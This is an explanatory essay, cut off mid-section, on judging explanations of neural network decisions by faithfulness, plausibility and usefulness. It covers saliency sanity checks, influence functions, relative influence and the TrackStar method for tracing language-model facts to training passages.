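# Must explanations of neural network decisions make sense to their users?

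## Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, often billions of them. Nobody sets these numbers by hand, and reading them does not reveal why one photograph was labeled "cat" and the next "dog", so researchers have developed methods for explaining single outputs. Engineers use these explanations to find errors, a doctor may want one before trusting a diagnosis, and United States law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. An explanation can misdescribe the network. It can also be correct but look absurd to the person who receives it, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

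Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat". One explanation is a heat map that shows the pixels that mattered most in bright colours. Another picks out the part of the internal computation that produced the label, perhaps a few dozen units and the connections between them. A third lists the training photographs that made the network more likely to choose "cat". *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these feature attribution, component attribution and data attribution, and shows that all three rely on much the same techniques. The most direct is to change something and see how the output changes, for example by greying out a patch of the photograph, switching off a unit, or retraining the network without one of the training photographs. All three explanations can be true at once, because each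 describes a different part of how the network produced the label.

Training a network again for every photograph is far too expensive, so many methods estimate the effect with calculus instead. Training is the process of adjusting the parameters, in many small steps, so that the network's outputs on a large set of examples come closer to the right ones. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is on a given example. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss on an example, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other, which is roughly how a formula can estimate the influence of a training example without retraining. (Heat-map methods often use a related quantity, also called a gradient: the sensitivity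 of the output to a small change in each pixel.)

### True explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. It is plausible if it looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. It is intuitive if a person can see the link between the reason and the decision without further help. An explanation can be plausible without being intuitive. For example, a patient may find a heat map over a chest scan convincing but have no idea why the bright patch should mean pneumonia. An explanation is useful if it makes a given person better at a given task, such as predicting, correcting or contesting the model. The same heat map may help a radiologist but not the patient.

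Papers on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility usually cite an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The terms are older, but many earlier papers did not distinguish them. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator trained on human-written justifications to justify each of a model's decisions. Its output reads like a human reason, but nothing in the set-up ties it to the model's computation. They then imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

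Experiments have also found explanations that are faithful but implausible. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, took networks that answer questions and repeatedly deleted the least important word of the question for as long as the answer stayed the same. They cut one question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", down to the single word "did". The network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The word "did" was enough for the network, but it makes no sense to a person as a reason for the answer. People who got the shortened questions scored about 32 out of 100 on this task, down from about 81. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They masked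 95 percent of an image, leaving nothing that a person could recognise, and some networks still classified it with confidence.

Feng and colleagues rightly blame the model in these cases, not the explanation, because the model had never learned to lower its confidence on nonsense. The Tesla example shows that "did" is enough when the rest of the question is gone, but not that the network relied on "did" when the whole question was there.

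An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking maps and do better at their task, even though every map misrepresents the model.

| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
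| "The word 'did' was enough for this answer" (Feng and colleagues) | Yes, as a statement about what suffices | No | To an engineer looking for faults |
| A justification from a generator that learned from human justifications (Jacovi and Goldberg) | No guarantee | Yes | Dangerous to a judge who takes it for the model's reasoning |
| Content words when the model is right, punctuation when it is wrong (Jacovi and Goldberg) | No, by design | Only when the model is right | Yes, for deciding when to trust the model |

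Each property needs its own kind of test. To test faithfulness, researchers change the model, its input or its training data and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these tests should not use human judgments. To test plausibility, researchers ask people to judge the explanation, or compare it with reasons that people gave. Some simpler tests of plausibility don't involve asking people. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) require that a training example offered as the reason for a label at least have that label, so "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" fails. To test usefulness, researchers measure how well people do a task with and without the explanation.

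### The model randomization test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test of faithfulness, which is also one of the simplest. It was designed for saliency maps, which are heat maps over images. A researcher computes the map for a trained network and an image, then replaces the trained weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the network learned. The researcher computes the map again with the same method and image, and measures how similar the two maps are, for instance by checking whether they rank the pixels in the same order. If the maps match, the method produces the same explanation for a network that has learned nothing, so the map cannot be about what the trained network learned.

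For a model with output $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, because each weight is the sensitivity of the output to one input. Replacing the weights with random numbers changes the explanation, so the method passes the randomization test. A method that returned the inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ would fail, because it would give the same result for any weights.

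Adebayo and colleagues randomized real networks all at once, one layer at a time, and in a cascade from the output down to the input. Plain gradients changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave the same maps however much of the network they randomized. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM. Some popular methods changed only partly. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a junco (a small bird) stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though the signs of the pixel scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

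A map can still show a bird after the network's weights have been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network, and the two looked strikingly alike. A viewer who sees the bird's outline and knows that the label is "junco" concludes that the network looked at the bird. In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which could only be memorized, and Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. However, a map that persists after randomization may still reflect the network's architecture, which randomizing the weights doesn't change.

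Passing the randomization test is only a minimum. The test is meant to check that an explanation depends on the network's weights, but an explanation can depend on them and still be wrong, or pass without depending on them at all. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure random noise get excellent scores because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also found that Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient methods in a different test, in which they blurred the supposedly important regions and measured how far the network's confidence dropped.

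Failing the randomization test is not always conclusive either. When experimenters randomize only the upper layers, the lower ones still do not respond to features such as the smooth surface of a lake, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. The test is therefore safest when the whole network is randomized. If the network's behaviour then changes completely but the explanation stays the same, something is wrong with the explanation.

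*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, extends the test beyond images to any type of explanation for which similarity can be measured. Explanations of language models have done poorly on such tests. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity down into features. Another language model then describes these features in words. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. Unlike features from trained models, those from random models tended to respond to single words and did not grow more abstract in later layers, but the standard score did not reflect this difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of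 the autoencoder instead of the model and got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It recommends comparison with a randomized network but calls this test "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and the test does not help to choose among them.

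### How researchers measure faithfulness now

The definition of faithfulness has shifted a little since 2020. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted an explanation to reflect the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin, Němeček and Biega want it to reflect the model's behaviour for a particular input (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). Behaviour is easier to test but arguably a weaker standard, since two different computations can produce the same behaviour.

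The larger trouble is that the tests disagree. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score for its chosen label on input $x$, and let an explanation name a set of words $R$. Two common measures are:

- Sufficiency: $s(x)$ minus the score when only the words in $R$ remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness: $s(x)$ minus the score when only the words in $R$ are gone. Higher is better.

Suppose a model gives a film review containing the words "superb", "wonderful" and "moving" a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.8 with "superb", "wonderful" or both but without "moving", 0.6 with "moving" alone, and 0.9 with "moving" and either of the others. If the explanation is "superb", keeping only that word lowers the probability by 0.1 (sufficiency), while removing it lowers the probability by 0 (comprehensiveness) because "wonderful" remains. If the explanation is "moving", sufficiency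 is 0.3 and comprehensiveness is 0.1. Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness, so sufficiency favours "superb" and comprehensiveness favours "moving".

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, which tests whether the explanation's scores predict how much the output changes when the input does. In their view, none of the measures is faulty. "Because of 'superb'" may mean that the word was enough, or that the outcome depended on it. Requiring accuracy does not determine which meaning to use, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. This seems right, but it also lets a company see the scores first and then pick the measure that makes its explanations look best.

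A common test of the explanations that language models write about their own answers adds one factor to the prompt. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), adding the word "secretly" to a story about a colleague flips the model's answer, so a faithful explanation should mention the word. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) objects that a model could pass every such test even if its explanation never draws on the internal cause. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) intervenes on the model's parameters, because a model can recover from them what was deleted only from the text. None of these tests is an accepted standard. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes the existing measures as proxies, and in *When Do Explanations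 Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) two of them disagreed on about 48 percent of cases in one set of questions.

Explanations that point to a network's internal components have a similar problem. The usual test keeps a small circuit, replaces the signals from the rest of the network, and scores the circuit's faithfulness by how closely the output matches the intact model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In 13 to 24 percent of the pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because matching the model's probabilities is a different target from matching its answers. Others are a real flaw in the test, because the replaced signals put the circuit in conditions that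 never occur in the intact network. Restoring selected original signals reversed 96 of the 100 wrong rankings that the researchers examined.

The direct way to test an explanation that points to training examples is to remove those examples and retrain the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) plants false facts in the training data, removes the ten examples that a method ranks highest for each fact, retrains, and checks whether the model is less likely to repeat the falsehood. The linear datamodeling score, described in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), requires many models, each trained on a random subset of the data. The scores that the method gives to each model's training examples are added up, and ranking the models by these sums should give the same order as ranking them by their actual outputs.

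Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoid most of the retraining by teaching a language model invented facts, so they know which documents it learned each fact from. TRAK, a widely used gradient-based method, recovered about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10 percent when each appeared in fifty. Plain word matching did well throughout. But word matching doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents for a network with random weights, and therefore fails the randomization test even when it finds the true sources.

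## Classifiers: predictions explained by outliers and by examples of another class

Word matching finds sensible documents without using the model. Influence functions do depend on the model, but the training examples they pick out often look absurd. This happens even with small classifiers, which are networks that choose one label for an input from a fixed list. Retraining a small classifier without a given example takes little compute, so researchers can check whether an absurd-looking example mattered.

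### Estimating influence from gradients

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. The derivation here follows Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite's *RelatIF* (2020).

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\ell(z, \theta)$ for its loss on an example $z$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes the average loss $L(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples, so each example has a weight of $1/n$. Now raise the weight of example $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The best parameters shift slightly, to $\theta_\varepsilon$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

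$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + g_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, and $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the loss on a test input changes at the rate $-g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$. Barshan and colleagues flip the sign, so that a positive score means a helpful example:

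$$I(\text{test}, i) = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Removing the example means lowering its weight from $1/n$ to zero, which should raise the loss on the test input by about $I/n$. Each part of the formula has a job:

- The training gradient $g_i$ is the pull of the example on the parameters. If the model already fits the example perfectly, the pull is close to zero.
- The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ turns this pull into a movement. Where the loss curves sharply, the other training examples hold the parameters in place and they barely move. Where the loss is flat, the same pull moves them a long way.
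- The test gradient $g_{\text{test}}$ measures how much the movement matters for the input in question. A movement at right angles to it makes no difference.

The estimate can be close to exact, as in this model with one parameter. If we fit a single number $\theta$ to 100 data points, with half the squared distance as the loss, the best $\theta$ is the average, say 10, and the Hessian is 1. A data point of 109 has the gradient $10 - 109 = -99$, so the estimate is that removing it lowers $\theta$ by $99/100$, to 9.01. The exact value is 9, the average of the other 99 points. A data point of 10 has a gradient of zero, and removing it doesn't change $\theta$.

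The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for an average but usually fail for neural networks.

### Why the same outliers explain everything

The data point of 109 also shows why the absurd explanations occur. A model fits outliers and mislabelled examples badly, so they have large gradients, which give them high influence scores on almost any input.

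Take a model with two parameters and set the Hessian to the identity matrix, so that influence is just the dot product of two gradients. Test input A has the gradient (1, 0) and test input B has (0, 1). The training set contains an outlier and two typical examples, one resembling each test input:

| Training example | Gradient | Influence on A | Influence on B | Relative influence on A | Relative influence on B |
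|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Typical, like A | (1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| Typical, like B | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

The outlier has the most influence on both inputs because its gradient is five times as long as the test gradients, even though it isn't closely aligned with either of them. A person who asked about A and then about B would get the same strange example both times.

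Relative influence, the remedy that Barshan and colleagues propose, divides an example's influence by its effect on the whole model. They start from a question with a limit built in: if the parameters may move by at most a distance $\delta$, which training example should one reweight to change the loss on this input the most? Reweighting example $i$ by $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by $|\varepsilon| \, \lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert$, so the largest permitted $\varepsilon$ is $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert$. The largest possible change in the test loss is then proportional to the size of

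$$\frac{I(\text{test}, i)}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}.$$

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's loss instead of the movement of its parameters, and divides by $\sqrt{I(i,i)}$, where $I(i,i)$ is the example's influence on itself. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, both versions divide by the length of the training gradient. The ranking then depends only on the angle between the two gradients, and the outlier ranks below the typical example in both versions.

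Real classifiers behave much like this. Barshan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, deer and trucks, and found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. These 50,000 selections could all have been different images, but plain influence selected only 4,869 different ones. The network also had low confidence in their labels, giving them a mean probability of 0.511. Relative influence selected 26,430 different images, whose labels had a mean probability above 0.9.

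A network that classified surnames by language shows more clearly how odd the explanations are. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training examples were Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai and other Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese. Training on these errors probably moved the parameters strongly towards "Russian", which helps with any Russian name. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Haryukov and others with the same ending as the input, and most people would immediately see why those names were relevant.

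On CIFAR-10, the examples that relative influence chose overlapped with the nearest neighbours of the test images by less than 6 percent, so the method does not just look up similar inputs. It can also explain mistakes. When the network misclassified a red truck as a car, relative influence returned photographs of red cars of a similar shape.

Barshan and colleagues also checked the scores by retraining. For each of 100 handwritten test digits from MNIST, they removed the training example that each method ranked highest and retrained with the same random seed. Removing plain influence's choice changed the loss on the test digit by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 or 0.0086 for the two versions of relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors were between 0.002 and 0.003, so the gap between plain and relative influence could be chance. However, removing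 plain influence's choices moved the model's parameters by 0.039, compared with 0.004 for relative influence, a difference too large to be chance. This is good evidence that relative influence finds examples that matter to the input but have little effect on everything else. The model was a logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions of the derivation, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

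### The identical class and subclass tests

Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen ways of choosing a training example to explain a prediction, using image, text and tabular data. Their identical class test checks only the top-ranked example, which must belong to the predicted class, so a dog fails as an explanation for the label "cat".

The identical subclass test is stricter than the class test. Explaining "this cat is an animal" with a photograph of a frog passes the class test, since a frog is also an animal, but it would puzzle many people. Hanawa and colleagues divided the original classes at random into two groups, trained a network only to tell the groups apart, and required the top example for a cat to be another cat. They used random groups so that no method could benefit from a particular taxonomy. They counted only correct predictions and confirmed that their networks still distinguished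 the hidden subclasses, because otherwise even a perfect explanation would fail the test.

| Method | Model randomization test | Identical class test | Identical subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |

The scores are average success rates. Influence functions depend on the trained weights, as the randomization test requires, but their top example has the wrong label nearly two-thirds of the time. Comparing raw inputs ignores the model, yet looks more sensible on both tests. Gradient cosine, which scores highest, is the cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients. It leaves out the Hessian, so it coincides with relative influence in the two-parameter example above.

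Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to the length of the gradients. A training example with a very large gradient is chosen as the explanation even if that gradient is only slightly aligned with the input's. On CIFAR-10, the same few images were chosen repeatedly, whatever the class of the input.

The near-perfect class score of gradient cosine is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation uses the labels. In a linear classifier, the gradient cosine of two examples is the cosine between their inputs multiplied by the cosine between their residuals. A residual is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the probability of the correct class. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog. A test cat with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training cat might have (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and a training dog (0.4, −0.6, 0.2).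 The dot product with the test cat is 0.21 for the cat and −0.22 for the dog. The residuals of two examples with the same label can never have a negative dot product, whereas those of examples with different labels often do. The subclass score is better evidence, because residuals alone did no better than chance on that test.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, reject the class test altogether. A model learns to recognise cats partly from photographs without cats, because it has to find features that one group has and the other lacks. Examples of the other class can therefore be real evidence, and a method that reports them may be correct. For example, in a linear classifier with two classes, if the Hessian is ignored, a dog photograph has positive influence on the prediction "cat" exactly when its features point away from those of the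 input. The explanation would then be "this is a cat because it is unlike that dog", which is a good reason, but nobody could guess it from seeing the dog alone.

An explanation that fails the class test is implausible, but it may still be faithful. Hanawa and colleagues present the test as a minimal requirement for plausibility, which seems fair for explanations of the form "this is a cat because a similar image was a cat". It would be a mistake to use the test to decide which method is most accurate.

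### Users, developers and the choice of question

Hanawa and colleagues argue that implausible examples matter even when the model's predictions are accurate. An explanation such as "cat, because of this dog" looks like a logical error, so they expect users to conclude that the model is making mistakes and eventually ignore it. They base this on algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make errors. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it on users, and the research they cite was on algorithms that had actually made errors. Barshan and colleagues also think that strange examples undermine trust, and they too leave the question to a future user study.

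Barshan and colleagues add that a developer may want these same examples. Debugging a model requires finding mislabelled and very unusual training data, and plain influence ranks those at the top. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They gave a fifth of the training images in CIFAR-10 wrong labels and ranked the images by their estimated harm to predictions on a clean set. Of the top 1 percent according to an influence function, 96 percent were mislabelled, compared with 19 percent for a random choice. Ranking by similarity inside the network, which returns images that look related, reached only 25 percent. When they removed the top tenth and retrained, the best variant of the influence function raised test accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while removal by similarity lowered it. They ranked images by harm to a whole test set,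 which differs somewhat from explaining one prediction, but large gradients dominate both rankings.

Relative influence might be a better explanation than plain influence, or it might answer a different question. Li and colleagues offer a way to decide. They argue that every influence score depends on which behaviour is being explained, how the training data is changed, and how the model is assumed to adjust. Two methods can therefore disagree because one estimates badly or because they are based on different choices. In a model simple enough to compute everything exactly, changing a single choice changed how the training examples ranked by influence. For instance, the effects of one extra training step had almost no correlation with the effects of fully re-optimizing the model after a tiny change in a training example's weight.

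Li and colleagues don't discuss relative influence, but in their terms it differs from plain influence in how it changes the training data. Plain influence changes every example's weight by the same amount, while relative influence changes each weight by however much would shift the model by a fixed amount. The outlier in the two-parameter model therefore gets only about a fifth of the change that the typical examples get. A user who learns from relative influence that the typical example "mattered most" for input A, and concludes that removing it would change the loss the most, is misled, because removing the outlier would change the loss three times as much.

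Relative influence is often more useful to someone who wants to know what is special about one prediction. An outlier that affects every prediction does little to explain why this photograph became a "cat" and the next one a "dog". But Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, point out that people affected by a model's decision might use influential training examples to contest it if those examples are noisy or of poor quality. Relative influence tends to hide such examples. Barshan and colleagues' division, with typical examples for users and outliers for developers, is therefore a little too simple, because someone who wants to challenge a decision has more use for a mislabelled example than for a typical one.

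### Do the estimates match retraining?

If an influence function returns a strange example, the example may really have affected the prediction, or the estimate may be wrong. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the estimates against retraining. For each test image, they removed each of the 40 training images with the highest influence scores in turn, continued training from the existing parameters, and correlated the estimated changes in loss with the actual changes.

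The correlation was high, at 0.95, for a very small network (2,600 parameters) trained on handwritten digits with weight decay, when measured on the test image with the highest loss. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss surface more like a simple bowl. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.41. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network, the correlation was 0.24 even with weight decay, and on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15. The choice of test image also made a large difference. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.64 for the image with the highest loss and 0.25 for one with an ordinary loss.

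For the same ResNet-18, two of the five most influential training images for a photograph of a bird came from other classes, including deer. For a photograph of an airplane, all five were airplanes. On ImageNet, the explanations for a gila monster (a spotted lizard) included a gecko and a salamander, but also a stingray, a coral fungus and a barrow.

Basu and colleagues discuss these cases in terms of faithfulness and plausibility. In their view, influence functions that work are faithful because they show what the model would have done if certain data were excluded, but approximation errors can make them unfaithful. Basu and colleagues do not report whether removing the deer changed the prediction for the bird. The network may have learned something about backgrounds from the deer, or the estimate may have been wrong. A person looking at the deer cannot tell which, and the modest correlations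 for that kind of network give little reason for confidence in the estimate. The same doubt applies to the airplanes, although few users would think to question them.

Retraining itself may also not give a stable answer. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, varying only the random starting values of the parameters. The correlation between different networks' influence scores was 0.023 for influence functions, 0.043 for actual removal and retraining, and 0.955 for gradient cosine.

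Explanations can be unstable in this way and still be faithful, because two networks with different starting points can rely on different training examples. Gradient cosine might be stable partly because it reflects the data more than the particular network. But if the effect of removing an example depends mostly on chance, "the model would have decided differently without this photograph" is a weak claim, even when a retraining run seems to confirm it.

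Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of a training image's apparent influence could be due to chance. They trained small classifiers repeatedly with and without each training image, and found that the effect on a test image usually didn't stand out from the random variation between runs. With different starting points, the average p-value (the probability of an effect at least this large if only chance were at work) was 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10 photographs, far above the customary limit of 0.05. A few pairs of training and test images showed a clear effect consistently across runs, and they advise trusting influence estimates only for such pairs. Their training sets had just 150 and 500 images, and one image would presumably matter even less in a larger set.

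Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over many networks. As a check, they stamped a small mark on some training images, gave those images a wrong label, and tested whether the methods would identify them as the reason the network mislabelled test images with the same mark. All the averaged methods succeeded on digits, but on handwritten letters influence functions failed and gradient cosine succeeded. This is a better test than comparing labels, because the experimenters know which images caused the mistake.

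### What influence functions estimate

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accept that influence functions predict the results of retraining badly, but deny that this makes them inaccurate. They divided the mismatch between the predictions and the results of retraining into five parts and measured each.

Much of the mismatch between influence functions and actual retraining arises because retraining from scratch can produce a quite different network, whereas the influence function describes small changes around the existing one. Another part comes from damping. A neural network's Hessian often has no inverse, so researchers add a small number to its diagonal, which also keeps the parameters close to their current values. A third part arises because most networks could still improve when training ends, so a network trained further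 without one example also changes simply because it trains for longer. Basu and colleagues had seen this on ImageNet, where two more passes through the complete training set lowered the loss on one test photograph by 0.679.

Only the remaining two parts are errors of calculation. One comes from the straight-line approximation in the derivation, and the other from the shortcuts that researchers use to avoid inverting a huge matrix. For most of the networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

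Bae and colleagues then wrote down the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the trained parameters $\theta^s$ and find the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \; - \; \varepsilon\, \ell(z, \theta) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalizes any change, measured by $D$, in the network's predictions on its $N$ training examples. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, the example to remove, so that the network unlearns it. The third, which corresponds to the damping, keeps the parameters near their old values.

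On handwritten digits, influence estimates had a correlation of between 0.81 and 0.99 with this quantity for five kinds of network. With retraining from scratch, the correlation was between −0.55 and 0.45. Each experiment removed only 20 training examples, one at a time, and the rank correlation was sometimes much lower, at 0.52 for one network. Ranking matters because explanations usually show only the top-ranked examples. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the estimates are mostly noise. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong effect of depth.

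If Bae and colleagues are right, influence functions still largely describe the existing network, but they lose the interpretation that made them attractive. Basu and colleagues had called them faithful on the grounds that they show what the model would have done without certain data. On the new account, they show something closer to what this network would do if it forgot one example and kept everything else. That can be a faithful explanation, and perhaps a more relevant one, since the existing network made the decision. But few people who are given the deer as a reason for "bird" will understand it that way. The deer also remains just as strange a choice. Although the rest of the model stays nearly fixed, every example still gets the same change in weight, so outliers still rank highest.

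Later work has partly accepted this answer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for much larger networks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the original formulation's poor performance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give a different answer. They treat training as a random draw from the many networks that the same data could produce, and define influence as the change in the distribution of these networks when an example is removed. Under certain assumptions, the usual formula also follows from this definition, without requiring the loss to have a single lowest point.

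The distributional view shows effects that an average would miss. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from one training run to the next. A developer who wants repeatable training results would care about the second data point. But for a person facing a decision by one particular network, the distribution mainly describes networks that nobody used.

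Influence therefore still has several defensible definitions, and the deer could rank high under one and low under another. The idea behind relative influence has spread. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work on language models by scaling all gradients to the same length before comparing them, so that outliers cannot dominate the results.

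## Factual answers traced to passages that do not state the fact

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from web pages, books and other documents. Unlike the photographs used to train an image classifier, these documents can state an answer outright. When researchers search a model's whole training set for the passages that most influence its answers to factual questions, such as where the car maker Cadillac started, most of the passages they find do not state the fact. Most people would expect the explanation for the answer "Detroit" to be a supporting passage, meaning a training passage that states or implies the fact.

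### How TrackStar searches 365 million passages

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters, so they had every passage it learned from. The training set was English C4, which contains 365 million passages of web text. They wrote prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and selected 5,415 facts, some of which hardly appear in C4 while others appear hundreds of thousands of times. For each fact, they searched for the passages that most raised the probability of the right answer. The model gave that answer for about 71 percent of the facts, so for the rest, the search explains an answer that the model would not have given.

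Retraining the model without each passage is out of the question. So is storing the full gradients, since each one consists of about 8 billion numbers. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed, turns each passage's gradient into something smaller in four steps:

1. Divide each component by its typical size, so that a few parameters with habitually large gradients cannot dominate.
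2. Multiply the result by a random matrix, which shrinks it to 65,536 numbers. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so gradients that were similar stay similar.
3. Apply a correction that stands in for the inverse Hessian and weakens directions that many passages or many questions share.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The question and its answer go through the same steps, and the score of a passage is the dot product of the two results:

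$$\text{score}(p, q) = \frac{G_p \cdot G_q}{\lVert G_p \rVert \, \lVert G_q \rVert}, \qquad G = R^{-1/2} P \, \frac{g}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $V$ the average squared size of each component, $P$ the random matrix and $R$ the matrix from which the correction is computed. Dividing by the lengths makes this a form of relative influence, so outliers do not top every list. The finished index takes up 87 terabytes but can be used for any number of questions.

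Step 3 includes the correction because early versions mostly returned passages that repeated the prompt's wording. Suppose a gradient has only two components, one for the wording and one for the subject. The question about Carleton College has the gradient (3, 1), because the wording dominates. A passage that only repeats "is located in the following country" has (1, 0), and a passage about the college has (0, 1). The cosine with the question is 0.95 for the passage that repeats the phrase and 0.32 for the passage about the college. If the correction shrinks the first component to a tenth, the question's gradient becomes (0.3, 1) and the cosines become 0.29 and 0.96.

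The correction weakens roughly the 1,000 strongest directions that the questions share. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what to weaken is somewhat subjective. A passage that helped the model learn how to complete such a prompt contributed to the answer, but TrackStar is designed to rank it lower because it contains nothing about this particular fact.

### The tail-patch score

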